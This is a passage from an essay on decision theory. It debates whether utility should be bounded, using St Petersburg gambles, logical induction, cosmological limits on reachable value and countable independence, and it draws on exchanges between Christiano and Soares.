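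The same 6.8 could also arise without any uncertainty about the number. Suppose reality contains many universes with people in exactly this situation, and the universes in which the corner shop has milk carry 60 percent of the total weight. If the number is a weighted sum over universes, walking to the corner shop makes it exactly 6.8. The person might be certain of this and still not know whether they will find milk. Probabilities are then part of the definition of value, much as in Wei Dai's suggestion that they measure how much a person cares about different worlds.

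### Logical induction

Garrabrant, Soares and three colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016 as a general method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. They imagine a market where a share in "the quadrillionth digit of π is 7" is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and the share's price is the sentence's probability. The market updates its prices as more sentences are proved or disproved. Its prices form a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and his colleagues describe an algorithm that produces such prices but is far too slow to use. Roughly, if no trader can find a pattern in the distant digits of π, the market eventually prices each possible value of an uncalculated digit at about 1/10.

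These probabilities also give an expected value for an unknown quantity X between 0 and 1. At stage n, the expected value is the average of the probabilities that X is greater than 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n. Suppose the market's probabilities at stage 4 are as follows.

| sentence | probability |
|---|---|
| X is greater than 0 | 1 |
| X is greater than 1/4 | 0.8 |
| X is greater than 1/2 | 0.5 |
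| X is greater than 3/4 | 0.1 |

The expected value is (1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.6. Each quarter of the scale contributes 1/4 times the probability that X reaches it. Later stages divide the scale more finely.

The definition covers only quantities between 0 and 1. Changing the unit and zero point extends it to any quantity with known upper and lower limits, but a quantity without known limits would need infinitely many steps of a fixed size.

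Christiano's preferences about large universes can meet this restriction. The earlier formula L / (S + 10^11) gives the value of a finite universe with L happy lives and room for S. If every possible universe has a weight, and the weights add up to 1, the number can be the weighted sum of the universes' values. Each value lies between 0 and 1, so the number does too, however large the universes are. The number is also a sum over objects, as Christiano guessed, because each happy life adds its universe's weight divided by (S + 10^11). Logical induction could estimate such a number, but determining how it depends on an action would still require an account of actions not taken.

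### When the estimate diverges

If utility is one finite number, it cannot be unbounded, because it is its own upper bound. This may not be enough to avoid Christiano's proofs, since a person who doesn't know the number may be unable to rule out any of infinitely many possible values, and their estimate can diverge.

Suppose a program reads the binary digits of π, starting at a position so remote that nobody will ever calculate the digits there. It stops at the first 1 and outputs 2^n, where n is the number of digits it has read. It always stops, because π is irrational and so its digits can't be all zeros from some point on. The output is a definite finite number, and no chance is involved. But a person who sees no pattern in the digits will assign probability 1/2 to an output of 2, 1/4 to 4, 1/8 to 8 and so on. These are the probabilities in the St Petersburg gamble, so the person's expected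 output is infinite.

One could try to extend logical induction to this number by setting an upper limit and raising it at later stages, but the estimate would then depend on the limit.

| limit | estimate of the output |
|---|---|
| 2^10 | 11 |
| 2^20 | 21 |
| 2^100 | 101 |
| 2^1000 | 1,001 |

Suppose one action would make utility exactly 50 and another would make it equal to the program's output. With a limit of 2^20, the person chooses the certain 50. With a limit of 2^100, they choose the program, even though they have learned nothing more about π. Their estimate of its output is higher only because they considered larger possibilities.

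Christiano's contradictions arise in the same way. Suppose the program outputs 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, depending on where it finds the first 1. A sufficiently powerful computer could find out whether the output is positive or negative. Someone who can't calculate it faces the same lottery as in Christiano's proof about good and bad outcomes. If they rank their options by probability distributions over the number and accept weak dominance, running the program is both better and worse than making the number 0.

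Christiano anticipated this. He accepted that utility is a number but told Soares that one still has to handle its dependence on subjective uncertainty. In his view, the main question is whether a probability distribution represents that uncertainty, with utility as an expectation. If it does, the expectation over the unknown number can diverge just as an expectation over worlds can. If not, the person needs something to replace probabilities for this purpose. Someone could also exclude the distributions that cause divergence, as Garrabrant and Soares suggested for lotteries, but treating utility as a number provides no new reason to do so. Excluding beliefs about the π program seems especially hard, since the person would have to be confident that a stretch of digits they had never seen was unusual.

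If the number is a sum over objects, it may also not exist. Suppose reality contains a universe with weight 1/2 and two happy lives, another with weight 1/4 and four happy lives, another with weight 1/8 and eight, and so on. If each life adds its universe's weight to the total, every universe contributes 1, so the sum is infinite and a program adding up the contributions never finishes. This is the St Petersburg calculation, except that all the universes exist and nobody is uncertain about anything. Nesov's more general definition could make U infinite, but a person would then need a theory of infinite value to compare their options. If the universes also contained suffering, the total could depend on the order in which one adds the contributions.

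### Limits set by mathematics

Some of Soares's other guesses might stop the number from growing without limit. One is that there is a maximum utility, equal to the value of the best possible arrangement of all mathematical reality. Even if more copies of a flourishing civilisation are always better, reality may be able to support only a limited number.

Such a maximum helps only someone who knows something about how high it is. A person could be certain that a finite maximum exists and still give its possible values the St Petersburg probabilities. If they expect to get a fixed fraction of the maximum, their expected utility is infinite. Their estimates converge only if they know an upper bound on the maximum or think high values are sufficiently unlikely.

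Another guess appeals to ultrafinitism, the view that sufficiently large numbers don't exist or don't make sense. Soares isn't sure that an expression like 3^^^3 denotes a number before anyone has spent the time needed to write it out. He imagines that ordinary mathematicians might call his utilities unbounded, while an ultrafinitist wouldn't call their own utilities unbounded. An ultrafinitist could reject Christiano's proofs at the start, because they require an endless sequence of ever better outcomes. But people can compare some numbers that they can't write out. For example, 3^^^3 + 1 is greater than 3^^^3 if the expressions mean anything. An ultrafinitist would have to explain when such comparisons are legitimate and how to reason with probabilities without infinite sums, and Soares doesn't claim to know how.

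Soares also hopes that a better account of agents as parts of the world they reason about might resolve the problem. Kosoy thinks infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory she supports, answers many of the questions about such agents, but that those answers have almost nothing to do with whether utility is bounded. In her view, utilities in that theory should be bounded for the same reasons as in any other. Soares accepts that the two issues may be unrelated. He finds her theory plausible because it gives consistent answers, but still regards it as a guess because he cannot see from it where his own intuitions went wrong.

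### Whether universes are outcomes

Soares also has another explanation of what goes wrong that does not depend on utility being a single number. He is confident that probabilities and utilities work in everyday life. Someone deciding whether to go out for milk can divide the possibilities into a few actions and a few results, such as coming home with or without milk, then multiply each result's probability by its utility and add. He expects any better theory to give much the same advice in such cases, and Christiano agrees.

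They disagree about how to extend the method. Soares thinks it may have been a mistake to treat a whole universe as the same kind of thing as coming home with milk. His examples of universes include a branch of the quantum multiverse and a run of Conway's Game of Life, a simple computation in which cells on a grid switch on and off. He is comfortable giving a probability to the shop having milk, but much less comfortable giving one to the hypothesis that reality is a Game of Life.

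On this account, Christiano's contradictions show that something went wrong in extending everyday reasoning to the whole universe, but they do not identify the faulty step. Soares suggests that people may have removed the simplifications of everyday reasoning in the wrong way, taken limits badly or relied on a confused distinction between large and small universes, or that utility may be bounded. He thinks there are more options than the two Christiano offers, which are to bound utility or to stop multiplying probability by utility even in normal circumstances.

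The usual understanding of outcomes counts against this diagnosis, because it treats "home with milk" as shorthand for a complete world. Soares has to say that the short description is enough by itself and may not abbreviate any complete description. Jeffrey's theory shows that this position is coherent.

However, a gamble can diverge even when its outcomes are only partial descriptions of worlds. "The universe contains four billion people" is a partial description, just like "the shop has milk". The person from earlier, who started with a half chance of two billion people and halved the probability with each doubling, had an infinite expected population after considering only how many people there are, an ordinary question with infinitely many possible answers.

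They could try to keep the list short by dividing the answers into two outcomes.

| outcome | probability | average population |
|---|---|---|
| at most eight billion people | 7/8 | about 3.4 billion |
| more than eight billion people | 1/8 | infinite |

There are now only two outcomes, as in an everyday choice. But if value is proportional to population, the second outcome has no finite utility. The person could still assign it a finite number, say 20 billion, but that number would not follow from their beliefs about population sizes and how much they value each life. Moving the dividing line to a trillion people would not help, because the average above the line would still be infinite.

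Soares could reply that people rarely need to answer such questions. Going out for milk adds the same amount of value whatever the population is, so a person deciding whether to go can ignore the population. But they can't ignore it when the effects of a decision depend on how many people there are or could be, however coarsely they describe the outcomes.

By the end of the exchange, Soares was willing to "more-or-less buy" a version of Christiano's conclusion that, for questions about what kind of universe exists, one has to give up either unbounded utility or the idea that preferences depend on probability distributions over outcomes. He added that if one gives up the second, the problem may be treating universes as outcomes, or assigning probabilities to collections of outcomes that large, rather than multiplying probability by utility. He did not propose a replacement for universes in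 the theory. He said he was not very confused about how to act in real life, only about how to justify it formally.

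## Whether actual uncertainty about the size of the universe already diverges

Christiano thinks divergent gambles come up as soon as he asks how large the universe is, so someone with unbounded utility can't dismiss them as curiosities from stories about casinos. In his view, his own beliefs about the number of happy people already have the same structure as a St Petersburg gamble. He first became unhappy with unbounded utility while trying to estimate how valuable it is to speed up technological progress and how bad it would be if misaligned AI took over the world, rather than because of his proofs. With utility proportional to population, he could not get coherent answers.

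### Four ways to have more people

Christiano gives four examples. He admits that the physics in them is naive, and the probabilities are rough.

- Long-lived civilisations (at least 5 percent). Ordinary computation uses up energy, partly because erasing information gives off heat. A civilisation whose computations could run backwards as well as forwards might avoid nearly all of this cost and last extraordinarily long. There could then be over 10^100 times as many happy lives as he would otherwise expect.
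- Exponential returns (1 percent). The value such a civilisation creates might grow exponentially with the resources it gathers early on. This seems to favour colonising space quickly.
- Vast space (20 percent). Space might extend enormously further than anyone can reach, with civilisations like ours in much of it. In that case, he thinks, avoiding extinction matters more than speed.
- Every set of constants (5 percent). The standard model of particle physics contains numbers that nobody can explain, and reality might include a universe for every possible set of them. This could multiply the population by another 10^100.

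Christiano would lower the probability of the last example to 1 percent if the standard model had no unexplained constants. Strangely, someone who cares in proportion to population should then give roughly five times as much weight to the case where the constants stay unexplained, and plan as though physicists will never explain them.

The hypotheses can also be true together. Suppose that the hypotheses of long-lived civilisations, vast space and every set of constants are independent, and that each, if true, multiplies the population by 10^100. The probability that all three are true is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000, and the population would then be 10^300 times the usual estimate. This combination accounts for nearly all of the expected population.

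The expected population is still finite at this point, because three hypotheses have only eight combinations. It diverges only if the list of larger universes never ends and their probabilities fall too slowly. Christiano thinks both are true. Once he has accepted 10^100 times as many people, he finds 10^1000 times as many not much harder to accept. Some universes with 3^^^3 people seem to him only about 2^1000 times less likely than ours. Since 2^1000 is roughly 10^301, dividing 3^^^3 by it makes almost no difference. He has heard people argue that the world is probably giant, on the grounds that a giant world has more observers, but he has never heard anyone seriously argue that we should be certain it isn't.

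### Matching universes in different ways

Suppose, as a simplified example of the problem, that the population is large either because civilisations last a long time or because space is vast, but not both. The two explanations are equally likely, and each population size has the same probability under both.

| population | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probability of this population through long life | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | … |
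| probability of this population through vast space | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | … |
| population × probability, for either explanation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |

Whether the person should plan for vast space or long life seems to depend on how we match the universes. If we match each long-lived universe with the vast universe one column to the right, the vast universe contributes twice as much to the expected population in every pair (2 against 1, 4 against 2 and so on), which suggests planning for vast space and ignoring long life. If we instead match each vast universe with the long-lived one in the next column, the long-lived universe contributes twice as much, which suggests the opposite. If we match universes within columns, the two possibilities are equally important.

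Christiano's hypotheses allow the same moves. If he matches each universe with a version that also has long-lived civilisations, the long-lived versions dominate, and if he matches each with a vast version, the vast ones dominate. But if he matches long-lived universes directly with vast ones, he can ignore long life, because vast space is more likely and contains more people. He says that whenever he has seen someone rely on unbounded utility in a substantive argument, equally good reasoning could have supported the opposite conclusion.

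### Soares's replies

Soares isn't persuaded that his own beliefs diverge. He accepts that space may be vast and that other sets of constants may exist, but he thinks neither should affect what anyone does, because nobody can reach those places.

This reply doesn't cover the other two hypotheses, which concern our own future. Soares agrees that nobody knows whether reversible computing can support a very long future, and that much depends on the answer. But he doubts that value keeps growing in proportion to computing power. People care about continuing lives and stories that have already begun, so replacing a civilisation with a different one twice the size would not be twice as good. He finds increasing returns fairly plausible, since the lives of two people who can interact may be more than twice as good as those of two people in isolation, but he expects the effect to weaken at large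 scales. He adds that errors accumulate in any computation, which limits how long a reversible civilisation could last. A factor of 10^1000 might be possible, but he thinks much larger numbers would require overturning modern physics.

He adds that some of the hypotheses may turn out to be meaningless rather than improbable. He already treats infinite utility this way. He doesn't assign it zero probability, but he doesn't use the idea in his everyday reasoning, and the chance that he will find a use for it later doesn't oblige him to include it in his calculations now. He suspects a pattern in physics, in which space may be infinite but mostly out of reach, and time endless but mostly too disordered to use.

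The comparison works well for infinite utility, since people disagree about what the phrase would mean. It is less convincing for vast space, because a region 10^1000 times as large as the one we can see, with the same kinds of stars, is easy to describe in ordinary physics. For such cases, Soares has to rely on his claim that unreachable places are irrelevant. He says he would reconsider bounded utility if ordinary reasoning about the cosmos did diverge without suspicious assumptions.

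### Limits on reachable space and information

In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) develop the physical side of this argument in detail. They claim that any decision can affect only a finite amount of value, unless current physics is wrong in fairly specific ways.

Their first limit comes from the accelerating expansion of space. Suppose the distances between galaxies double every ten billion years. On a map that expands with space, a light signal travels half as far in each ten-billion-year period as in the one before, so it can never get further than twice the distance it covered in the first period. The actual limit, called the cosmological event horizon, is about 14.5 billion light years away, although we can see light from matter that is now up to 46.5 billion light years away.

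The horizon exists only if expansion keeps accelerating. Sandberg and Manheim express this condition using w, the ratio of pressure to density in whatever dominates the expansion. The reachable region is finite if w stays below −1/3, and they cite a measured value of −0.98 ± 0.06.

Their second limit concerns time. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilisation in an ever colder universe could perform unlimited computation with a finite supply of energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods. Sandberg and Manheim reply that accelerating expansion produces a faint radiation whose temperature never falls to zero. Correcting an error therefore always uses some energy, and a civilisation with finite resources can't correct errors forever. This supports Soares's point about reversible computing.

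A region of a given size and energy can also hold only so many bits, because packing in more would eventually create a black hole. Sandberg and Manheim calculate a maximum of about 8 × 10^121 bits for the reachable universe. *The Observer World* (2026) gives a similar figure of 10^122 bits for the observable universe, and puts the number of elementary operations it could have performed in its lifetime at about 10^121. A system with 10^122 bits has at most 2^(10^122) distinguishable states, which is far more than 10^1000 and far fewer than 3^^^3.

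If only finitely many states are possible, one of them is best, so Christiano's endless sequence of better outcomes can't exist. Sandberg and Manheim argue that this is true even for someone who considers one good infinitely better than another. Suppose a universe has room for at most ten each of three goods, where a single A matters more than any number of Bs, and a single B more than any number of Cs. Utilities of 121, 11 and 1 rank every combination correctly. (Their own formula gives A only 101, which ten Bs would outweigh.) But these utilities are only sure to give the right ranking when nothing is uncertain. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an A has an expected utility of 0.121, less than that of a single C, which is the wrong ranking for someone who would give up any number of Cs for any chance of an A.

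These limits apply to what is accessible from one place. *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* derives a similar bound and sets aside whether space as a whole is finite. *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound for Complexity, Quantum Information* asks whether such a bound limits only what observers can know or limits reality too. If information is the basis of physical reality, the bound limits all of reality, and Soares could use this to explain why some descriptions of larger universes fail to describe anything. The physics used to derive the bound does not determine which view is right.

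### What recent measurements say about the size of space

Cosmologists can't see past the observable region, but they can measure whether space within it is curved. If space is closed, like a three-dimensional version of a sphere's surface, its volume is finite. If it is flat or open, then in the simplest models it is infinite.

Evidence about the curvature of space has shifted. Most accepted theories of the universe's earliest expansion predict flat space, but 2018 data from the Planck satellite pointed to a closed universe with a significance of more than three standard errors, according to *Constraints on Spatial Curvature and Dark Energy Dynamics in the wCDM Model* (2025). *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) explains that newer data mildly favour an open universe, though how strongly depends on assumptions about the history of expansion. *Cosmological constraints from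 a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026), which uses a large survey of galaxies, puts the universe about 2.4 standard errors from flat, on the open side. The gap shrinks to less than two standard errors with a different analysis of the oldest light in the universe, and disappears if the analysis allows dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, to change over time. Such a change would also matter for the event horizon, because if dark energy eventually faded enough, the reachable region would keep growing without limit.

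*DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) reports a curvature parameter of 0.0021, with a standard error of 0.0011. Zero means space is flat, positive means open and negative means closed. The result is less than two standard errors from zero, so it is still consistent with flat space.

Someone who takes this measurement at face value and treats its error as normally distributed would give about a 3 percent probability to a closed universe. Close to zero curvature, the normal curve is almost level, so a range of curvatures a quarter as wide has a quarter of the probability. But a closed universe with a quarter of the curvature has eight times the volume.

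| curvature parameter | relative probability | volume at the flatter end, in observable universes | product |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.00004 to −0.00001 | 1 | 4.5 million | 4.5 million |
| −0.00001 to −0.0000025 | 1/4 | 36 million | 9 million |
| −0.0000025 to −0.000000625 | 1/16 | 290 million | 18 million |
| … | … | … | … |

Each row contributes twice as much as the one above, so the expected volume of space is infinite even if the universe is certain to be closed. If people are spread evenly through space, the expected number of people is infinite too. The calculation assumes that space has the simplest closed shape and the same curvature everywhere, and someone could reject it by arguing that nearly flat universes are much less likely than the level curve implies. But it relies on the error bar of an ordinary measurement, not on civilisations, simulations or exotic physics. The other 97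 percent of the probability doesn't make the expected volume finite, because most of it goes to universes that are infinite in the simplest models.

This supports Christiano's claim about beliefs. It doesn't answer Soares, since almost all of this volume lies beyond the event horizon.

### Finite size, finite influence and zero probability

People sometimes offer three different findings as reasons why expected value must be finite.

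- The universe is finite. This is not enough, because every universe in the table above is finite and the expected volume is still infinite.
- Our influence is finite. This is not enough either, because an impact that is certainly finite can still have an infinite expected size, like the prize in the St Petersburg gamble.
- Our beliefs assign zero probability to everything beyond some size. This does guarantee convergence, because if no possible impact is larger than M, the expected impact can't be larger than M.

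Physics provides evidence for the first two but can't establish the third. Someone might be 99.9 percent sure that Sandberg and Manheim's limits are correct, but if the remaining 0.1 percent is divided like the St Petersburg gamble, the expected value is still infinite. The same problem arises if they are confident now but open to persuasion, because a person's present probabilities should equal the average of those they expect to have later. Any chance that further study would give them divergent beliefs therefore makes their present beliefs divergent too.

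Sandberg and Manheim accept a version of this objection, saying that any probability that their argument is wrong would make the expected value infinite. They also suggest that physics is unlikely to change in a way that allows infinite value, since past discoveries, such as the limit on speed, have mostly ruled things out. A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper, *The Upper Limit of Value*, replies that they put the probability that physics is wrong about finitude above 0.1 percent, which is too high to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging.

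*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that well-confirmed physics justifies picking some finite limit, even a generous one, so that an artificial agent can model its environment with programs that have limited memory. This is sensible as a modeling choice, but as a belief it has the same drawback as a strict finite list of outcomes, because no observation could convince the agent that the limit was too low.

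Sandberg and Manheim have another way to exclude extreme possibilities. They imagine Robert, who gives a probability of 10^-100 to receiving $100 billion. Bank statements, newspapers and the word of everyone he knows might together favour the story by 10^50 to 1, and he would still be almost certain that it was false. They think it absurd for him to bet on something he could never come to believe, and conclude that a probability too low for any possible evidence to overcome shouldn't affect decisions. Their generous upper limit on the strength of evidence is about e^(10^123) to 1, based on the number of quantum states of the visible universe.

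With such a cutoff, only finitely many incompatible hypotheses can count, so the expected value is finite if each hypothesis has a finite value. But the cutoff does not rule out Christiano's example. A universe that is 2^1000 times less likely than ours needs only about 1,000 bits of evidence to become as likely, and would still dominate the calculation if it contained 3^^^3 people. Any very high limit on size has the same problem, because the sum converges but the least likely universes below the limit may still determine its value.

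A person can avoid divergence without being certain of a maximum size. Garrabrant's condition allows the probabilities to fall fast enough as the stakes rise instead, though even a small chance of a distribution that falls too slowly makes the expected value diverge again. Alternatively, the person could claim to have no idea which of two options does better beyond some size, so that the largest possibilities cancel out exactly. The difference between the options could then be finite even if neither has a finite value, but any lasting advantage for one option could make the difference diverge again.

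### Distant people who decide alike

Soares's claim that unreachable regions are irrelevant is safest if a choice matters only through its physical effects. Some decision theories also count what the choice implies about people who reason in the same way. Suppose someone can take $1,000 or have $1,000,000 sent to an exact duplicate far away, who faces the same choice. Neither can influence what the other chooses, so someone who considers only the effects of their own choice takes the $1,000. But if the two are bound to choose alike, each gets $1,000,000 if they send it and $1,000 if they don't. Even someone who thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that such a duplicate exists might value sending at 0.05 × $1,000,000, or $50,000.

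A large enough universe may contain many duplicates of a person. If N people all make the same decision, and each can save one life, the decision counts as saving N lives instead of one. Uncertainty about the size of space then makes N uncertain, and the expected number of lives saved can be infinite even though the event horizon limits what each person can cause.

Some choices remain easy. Saving two lives is still better than saving one, because with N duplicates the comparison is between 2N lives and N. A choice becomes difficult when one option works best in small universes and the other in large ones, because the large universes then determine the choice.

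Sandberg and Manheim list decision theories of this kind among the ways to resist their conclusion. They note that such theories imply infinite value only when combined with certain cosmologies, such as one in which every mathematical structure exists. They also find it "a bit perverse" to base ethics on these theories, since most arguments for them are that following them brings better results in some situations. Soares can't dismiss them so easily, because he and Yudkowsky developed one, called functional decision theory. He also agreed with Christiano that if 3^^^3 people make correlated decisions, the stakes are just as large. Although he is suspicious of distant places, he makes an exception for any whose inhabitants are thinking about us in particular, but it is unclear why duplicates who merely face the same choice should not count as well.

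### Reasoning before there is a theory

People making decisions about the far future have to act before this dispute is settled. Christiano recommends that they use their actual probabilities for different kinds of universe, give large universes no extra weight for their size, and prefer more flourishing within whichever universe they turn out to be in.

In Christiano's example, colonising space faster would double the value of the future if returns are exponential, which has a probability of 1 percent, and would otherwise change nothing. If a future with exponential returns is worth 10^100 times as much as an ordinary one, it accounts for almost all the expected value, so going faster raises the expected value by nearly 100 percent. Christiano's approach instead gives both futures a starting value of 1, so going faster raises the expected value from 1 to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01, or by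 1 percent. On this approach, reducing the risk of extinction by two percentage points would be worth more, because survival matters whether or not returns are exponential.

Christiano expects the eventual theory to give roughly the same advice, though he isn't very confident of this. If part of the advice has to be dropped, he thinks it is more likely to be the claim that doubling a civilisation within a given universe nearly doubles its value than the claim that a universe's importance grows far more slowly than its size. He suspects the choice of an interim theory makes little practical difference for Soares, because he takes Soares to put the risk of death from misaligned AI at around 99 percent, which leaves few other questions about the future that matter. But he strongly objects to using unbounded utility in the meantime to weigh extinction against faster expansion, because it gives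 inconsistent answers when combined with the current theory of choice.

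## Whether principles for infinitely many cases bind like finite ones

Christiano's contradictions depend on rules about infinitely many cases at once, and Savage's P7 is also such a rule. A person can consistently keep the finite versions of these rules, drop the infinite ones and have unbounded utility, as Goodsell does. This is reasonable only if the reasons for accepting a finite rule support its infinite counterpart less strongly.

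The finite rule is Savage's sure-thing principle. Suppose the possibilities are divided into finitely many cases, each with a positive probability. If B is at least as good as A given each case, B is at least as good overall, and if B is also better given one of the cases, B is better overall. For example, someone who would rather walk to the supermarket if it is raining, and also if it is dry, should prefer the supermarket before checking the weather. The countable sure-thing principle is the same except that the list of cases may be infinite. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that some of the strongest reasons for the finite principle support the countable one almost equally well.

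### Two St Petersburg tickets

Their main example is Lin, who values money in proportion to the amount. She owns ticket A, which pays the result of a St Petersburg gamble. Someone across town offers to trade her $100 plus ticket B, which pays the result of the same gamble with a different coin, for ticket A. The round trip would cost her $50.

| plan | what Lin ends up with |
|---|---|
| stay at home | A |
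| go and swap | B + $50 |
| go but keep A | A − $50 |

The two tickets offer the same chances of the same prizes, so Lin goes, intending to swap. On the doorstep she learns that B's coin has already landed and that B pays $16. Swapping would now get her $116, but A is worth more to her than any finite sum. Even a version of A that stopped after 117 tosses would be worth $117. So she keeps A and goes home $50 poorer than if she had never left. She would have done the same whatever B paid, because every possible payout is finite.

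Lin might do better by looking ahead. If she predicts that she will keep A, she stays at home and loses nothing. But Russell and Isaacs have another version for people who look ahead. The owner of B is coming to Lin's house to tell her what A pays, and will then offer her B for A and $100. She can pay $50 to prevent the visit.

| plan | what Lin ends up with |
|---|---|
| prevent the visit | A − $50 |
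| hear A's result and keep A | A |
| hear A's result and swap | B − $100 |

Lin knows that once she hears A's result, she will prefer B − $100 to A, however much A pays. She now prefers A − $50 to B − $100, so she pays $50 to avoid learning what her own ticket is worth. But if she had heard the result and kept the ticket, she would have been $50 better off in every possible case.

She could avoid both losses by choosing a plan at the start and following it even if it later looks bad. Russell and Isaacs think this amounts to giving up, since decision theory would then guide only her choice of plan.

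Someone with bounded utility doesn't have this problem. For example, if a prize of x dollars has utility x / (x + 10), a new ticket is worth about $4.31 to them. They would exchange a result of $2 or $4 for a new ticket and keep a result of $8 or more, so they can't tell before looking whether they will want to exchange.

### The countable principles

Lin's preferences violate the countable sure-thing principle. If we divide the possibilities by what B pays, she prefers A in every case, so the principle implies that A is better overall. If we divide them by what A pays, she prefers B in every case, so the principle also implies that B is better overall.

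Russell and Isaacs also state the principle for lotteries, where they call it countable independence. If each part of a mixture is replaced with something at least as good, the new mixture is at least as good as the old one, and if any replacement is an improvement, the new mixture is better. This combines the ideas in Christiano's dominance principles and leads to a much shorter proof. Let X be the St Petersburg gamble, which is better than each of its prizes. X is a mixture of those prizes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and it is also a mixture of copies of X with the same probabilities. Replacing each prize with a copy of X is always an improvement, so X is better than X.

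Christiano points out that a person who accepts the finite principle needs only a weak countable principle to get the strong countable principle. Suppose B is at least as good as A in every case and better in case 1. We can merge all the other cases into one. The weak countable principle, which involves no strict preference, implies that B is at least as good as A in the merged case. That leaves two cases, so B is better overall by the finite principle.

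### Infinite value without St Petersburg gambles

Countable independence rules out ordinary unbounded utility but not infinite value. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who thinks that, compared with staying at home, going to the aquarium is infinitely better than going to the park. She always prefers a higher chance of the aquarium, and considers the chance of the park only when the chances of the aquarium are equal. The table lists three lotteries from best to worst by her standards.

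| aquarium | park | home | expected value as a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | (0.3, 0.1) |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | (0.3, 0) |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | (0.2, 0.8) |

We can represent these preferences by assigning each of the three outcomes a list of two numbers, but not by assigning each a single ordinary number. The aquarium is worth (1, 0), the park (0, 1) and home (0, 0). To compare lotteries, we average each position separately, compare the averages in the first position, and compare those in the second only if the first are equal.

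Russell proved in a separate paper that all preferences that satisfy countable independence have this form. More exactly, suppose a person has complete and transitive preferences over lotteries with finitely or countably many outcomes. These preferences satisfy countable independence exactly when each outcome can be assigned a list of numbers between −1 and 1 so that the person's preferences rank lotteries by their average lists. The lists can be infinitely long, and can even have further positions after an infinite sequence of earlier ones.

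The numbers in every position must be bounded, not just those in the first. Someone who puts heaven above everything else but values years on earth in proportion to their number still violates countable independence, because they are in the same situation as Lin when they compare lotteries that offer no chance of heaven.

There must also be a most important position. A person may care infinitely more about today's happiness than tomorrow's, infinitely more about tomorrow's than the next day's, and so on. But they can't care infinitely more about each day's happiness than the previous day's, because then no day would be the most important. In that case, a lottery with some chance of a good outcome on each of these days would be better than each of its possible outcomes, however small the chances. The same requirement excludes a sequence of worlds worth ω, ω², ω³ and so on. Russell and Isaacs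 find these restrictions surprising and don't claim that they are intuitive.

They prove that countable independence is equivalent to two other conditions. One is the finite independence axiom together with limitedness, meaning there is no endless sequence of prospects each at least twice as good as the last, relative to some baseline. The other is that every lottery has a fair price, at least if we can invent new outcomes to serve as prices. Lin has no fair price for her ticket. Any finite sum is too low, but anything worth more than every finite sum is too high, because the gamble is certain to pay a finite sum. So even exotic numbers can't measure what the ticket is worth to her. Ord's value V avoids this problem only because Ord accepts trading a guaranteed V for a gamble that is sure to pay less.

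Goodsell lists Russell and Isaacs among the supporters of a finite upper limit on utility. But Russell and Isaacs have doubts even about limitedness, which is a weaker requirement, as Maggie's preferences show.

### McGee's bets

In 1999, Vann McGee argued that someone with unbounded utility can be led into a sure loss by accepting infinitely many favourable bets. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne present the bets as follows. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. An empty square in the table means that the bet has no effect.

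| | tails on toss 1 | toss 2 | toss 3 | toss 4 | expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bet 1 | 3 | | | | 1.5 |
| bet 2 | −4 | 9 | | | 0.25 |
| bet 3 | | −10 | 21 | | 0.125 |
| bet 4 | | | −22 | 45 | 0.0625 |
| … | | | | … | … |
| all bets together | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

(Bet 1 also loses 1 if the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero. Bet 5 loses 46 on toss 4.)

The expected gains from the bets add up to 2, but a person who accepts them all is certain to lose 1. Someone who accepts only the first four loses 1 with probability 7/8, wins 45 with probability 1/16 and otherwise breaks even. Each further bet makes the possible win larger but less likely, and accepting all of them leaves no possible win.

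A bound on utility prevents this, but McGee himself finds it unreasonable to require one. He argues that people with bounded utility should give up a thousand years of happiness for a Snickers bar today if the happiness starts far enough in the future. Russell and Isaacs note that this argument assumes the chocolate bar adds the same amount of utility however happy the person's future is.

Arntzenius and his colleagues blame the step from accepting each bet to accepting them all. They compare it to an offer Satan makes to Eve. He has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and she may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden of Eden. Eve cares most about staying and next about eating as much apple as possible. For each piece, she does better by taking it, whatever she does about the others, because it gives her more apple and can't turn a finite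 number of pieces into an infinite one. But taking them all would be absurd. She should take some large finite number, though there is no best number because one more piece is always better, and the same goes for McGee's bets.

Eve's problem involves neither chance nor unbounded utility, which suggests that unbounded utility is not the problem in McGee's case. Arntzenius and colleagues also divide each of McGee's bets among many people so that nobody can lose more than $1. For example, Bet 2 becomes four bets that each risk $1 to win $2.25. People with bounded utility can accept these bets if they value such small sums in proportion to the amount, yet together they still lose $1 to the bookmaker.

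Yudkowsky defends a similar position in the comments on his post *Trust in Bayes*. He would accept the first 3^^^3 of McGee's bets and be satisfied, since asking for the best number of bets is like asking for the largest integer. Another commenter, Neel Krishnaswami, accuses him of treating Dutch books as rational, and argues that expected utility is a reliable guide only if the expected value of a series of bets equals the sum of their separate expected values. Yudkowsky replies that bounded utility does not prevent every such trap. Someone whose utility reaches its limit at $1 could exchange 50 cents today for 75 cents tomorrow, then that for 87.5 cents the day after, and so on, and never collect anything. Krishnaswami answers that one can block this trap too, for example by discounting future rewards, so that eventually the extra money is not worth another day's wait.

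### People who cannot bind themselves

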